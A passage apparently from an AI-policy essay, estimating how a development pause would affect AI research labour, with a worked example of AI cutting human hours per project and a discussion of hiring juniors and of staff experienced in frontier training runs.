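All these estimates would matter less if AI systems could replace the missing recruits. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and each project takes 1,000 hours of human work. The laboratory completes 200 projects a year. If AI cuts the human work to 200 hours per project, the laboratory completes 1,000. Losing 12 researchers, as in the five-year case above, would still reduce that number by 12 percent. But AI could make up for the loss by cutting the work per project from 200 hours to 176, a small reduction compared with the earlier one from 1,000 to 200.

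A pause would make it harder to automate AI research, because laboratories could not train stronger models to assist their researchers. They could still improve the software around existing models and run more copies of them on chips no longer needed for training. A rule that allowed only older models to automate research, like one the AI Futures Project has suggested for pacing AI development, would leave more of the work to people.

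If AI takes over the work of junior researchers first, laboratories may hire fewer of them even without a pause. Today's juniors would be choosing research problems and checking results in ten years, so hiring fewer now could lead to a shortage of experienced staff unless AI has learned to do that work too.

New students would hardly affect how fast developers caught up after a pause. Gan's takeoff scenario lasts 18 months at full speed, so a student who enrolled at its start would still be in the second year of a bachelor's degree when it ended. The developers' speed would depend on their AI systems and the staff they had kept. After a five-year pause, the hardest people to replace would probably be those who had managed a frontier training run before it, since no one could legally have learned to do so during the pause.
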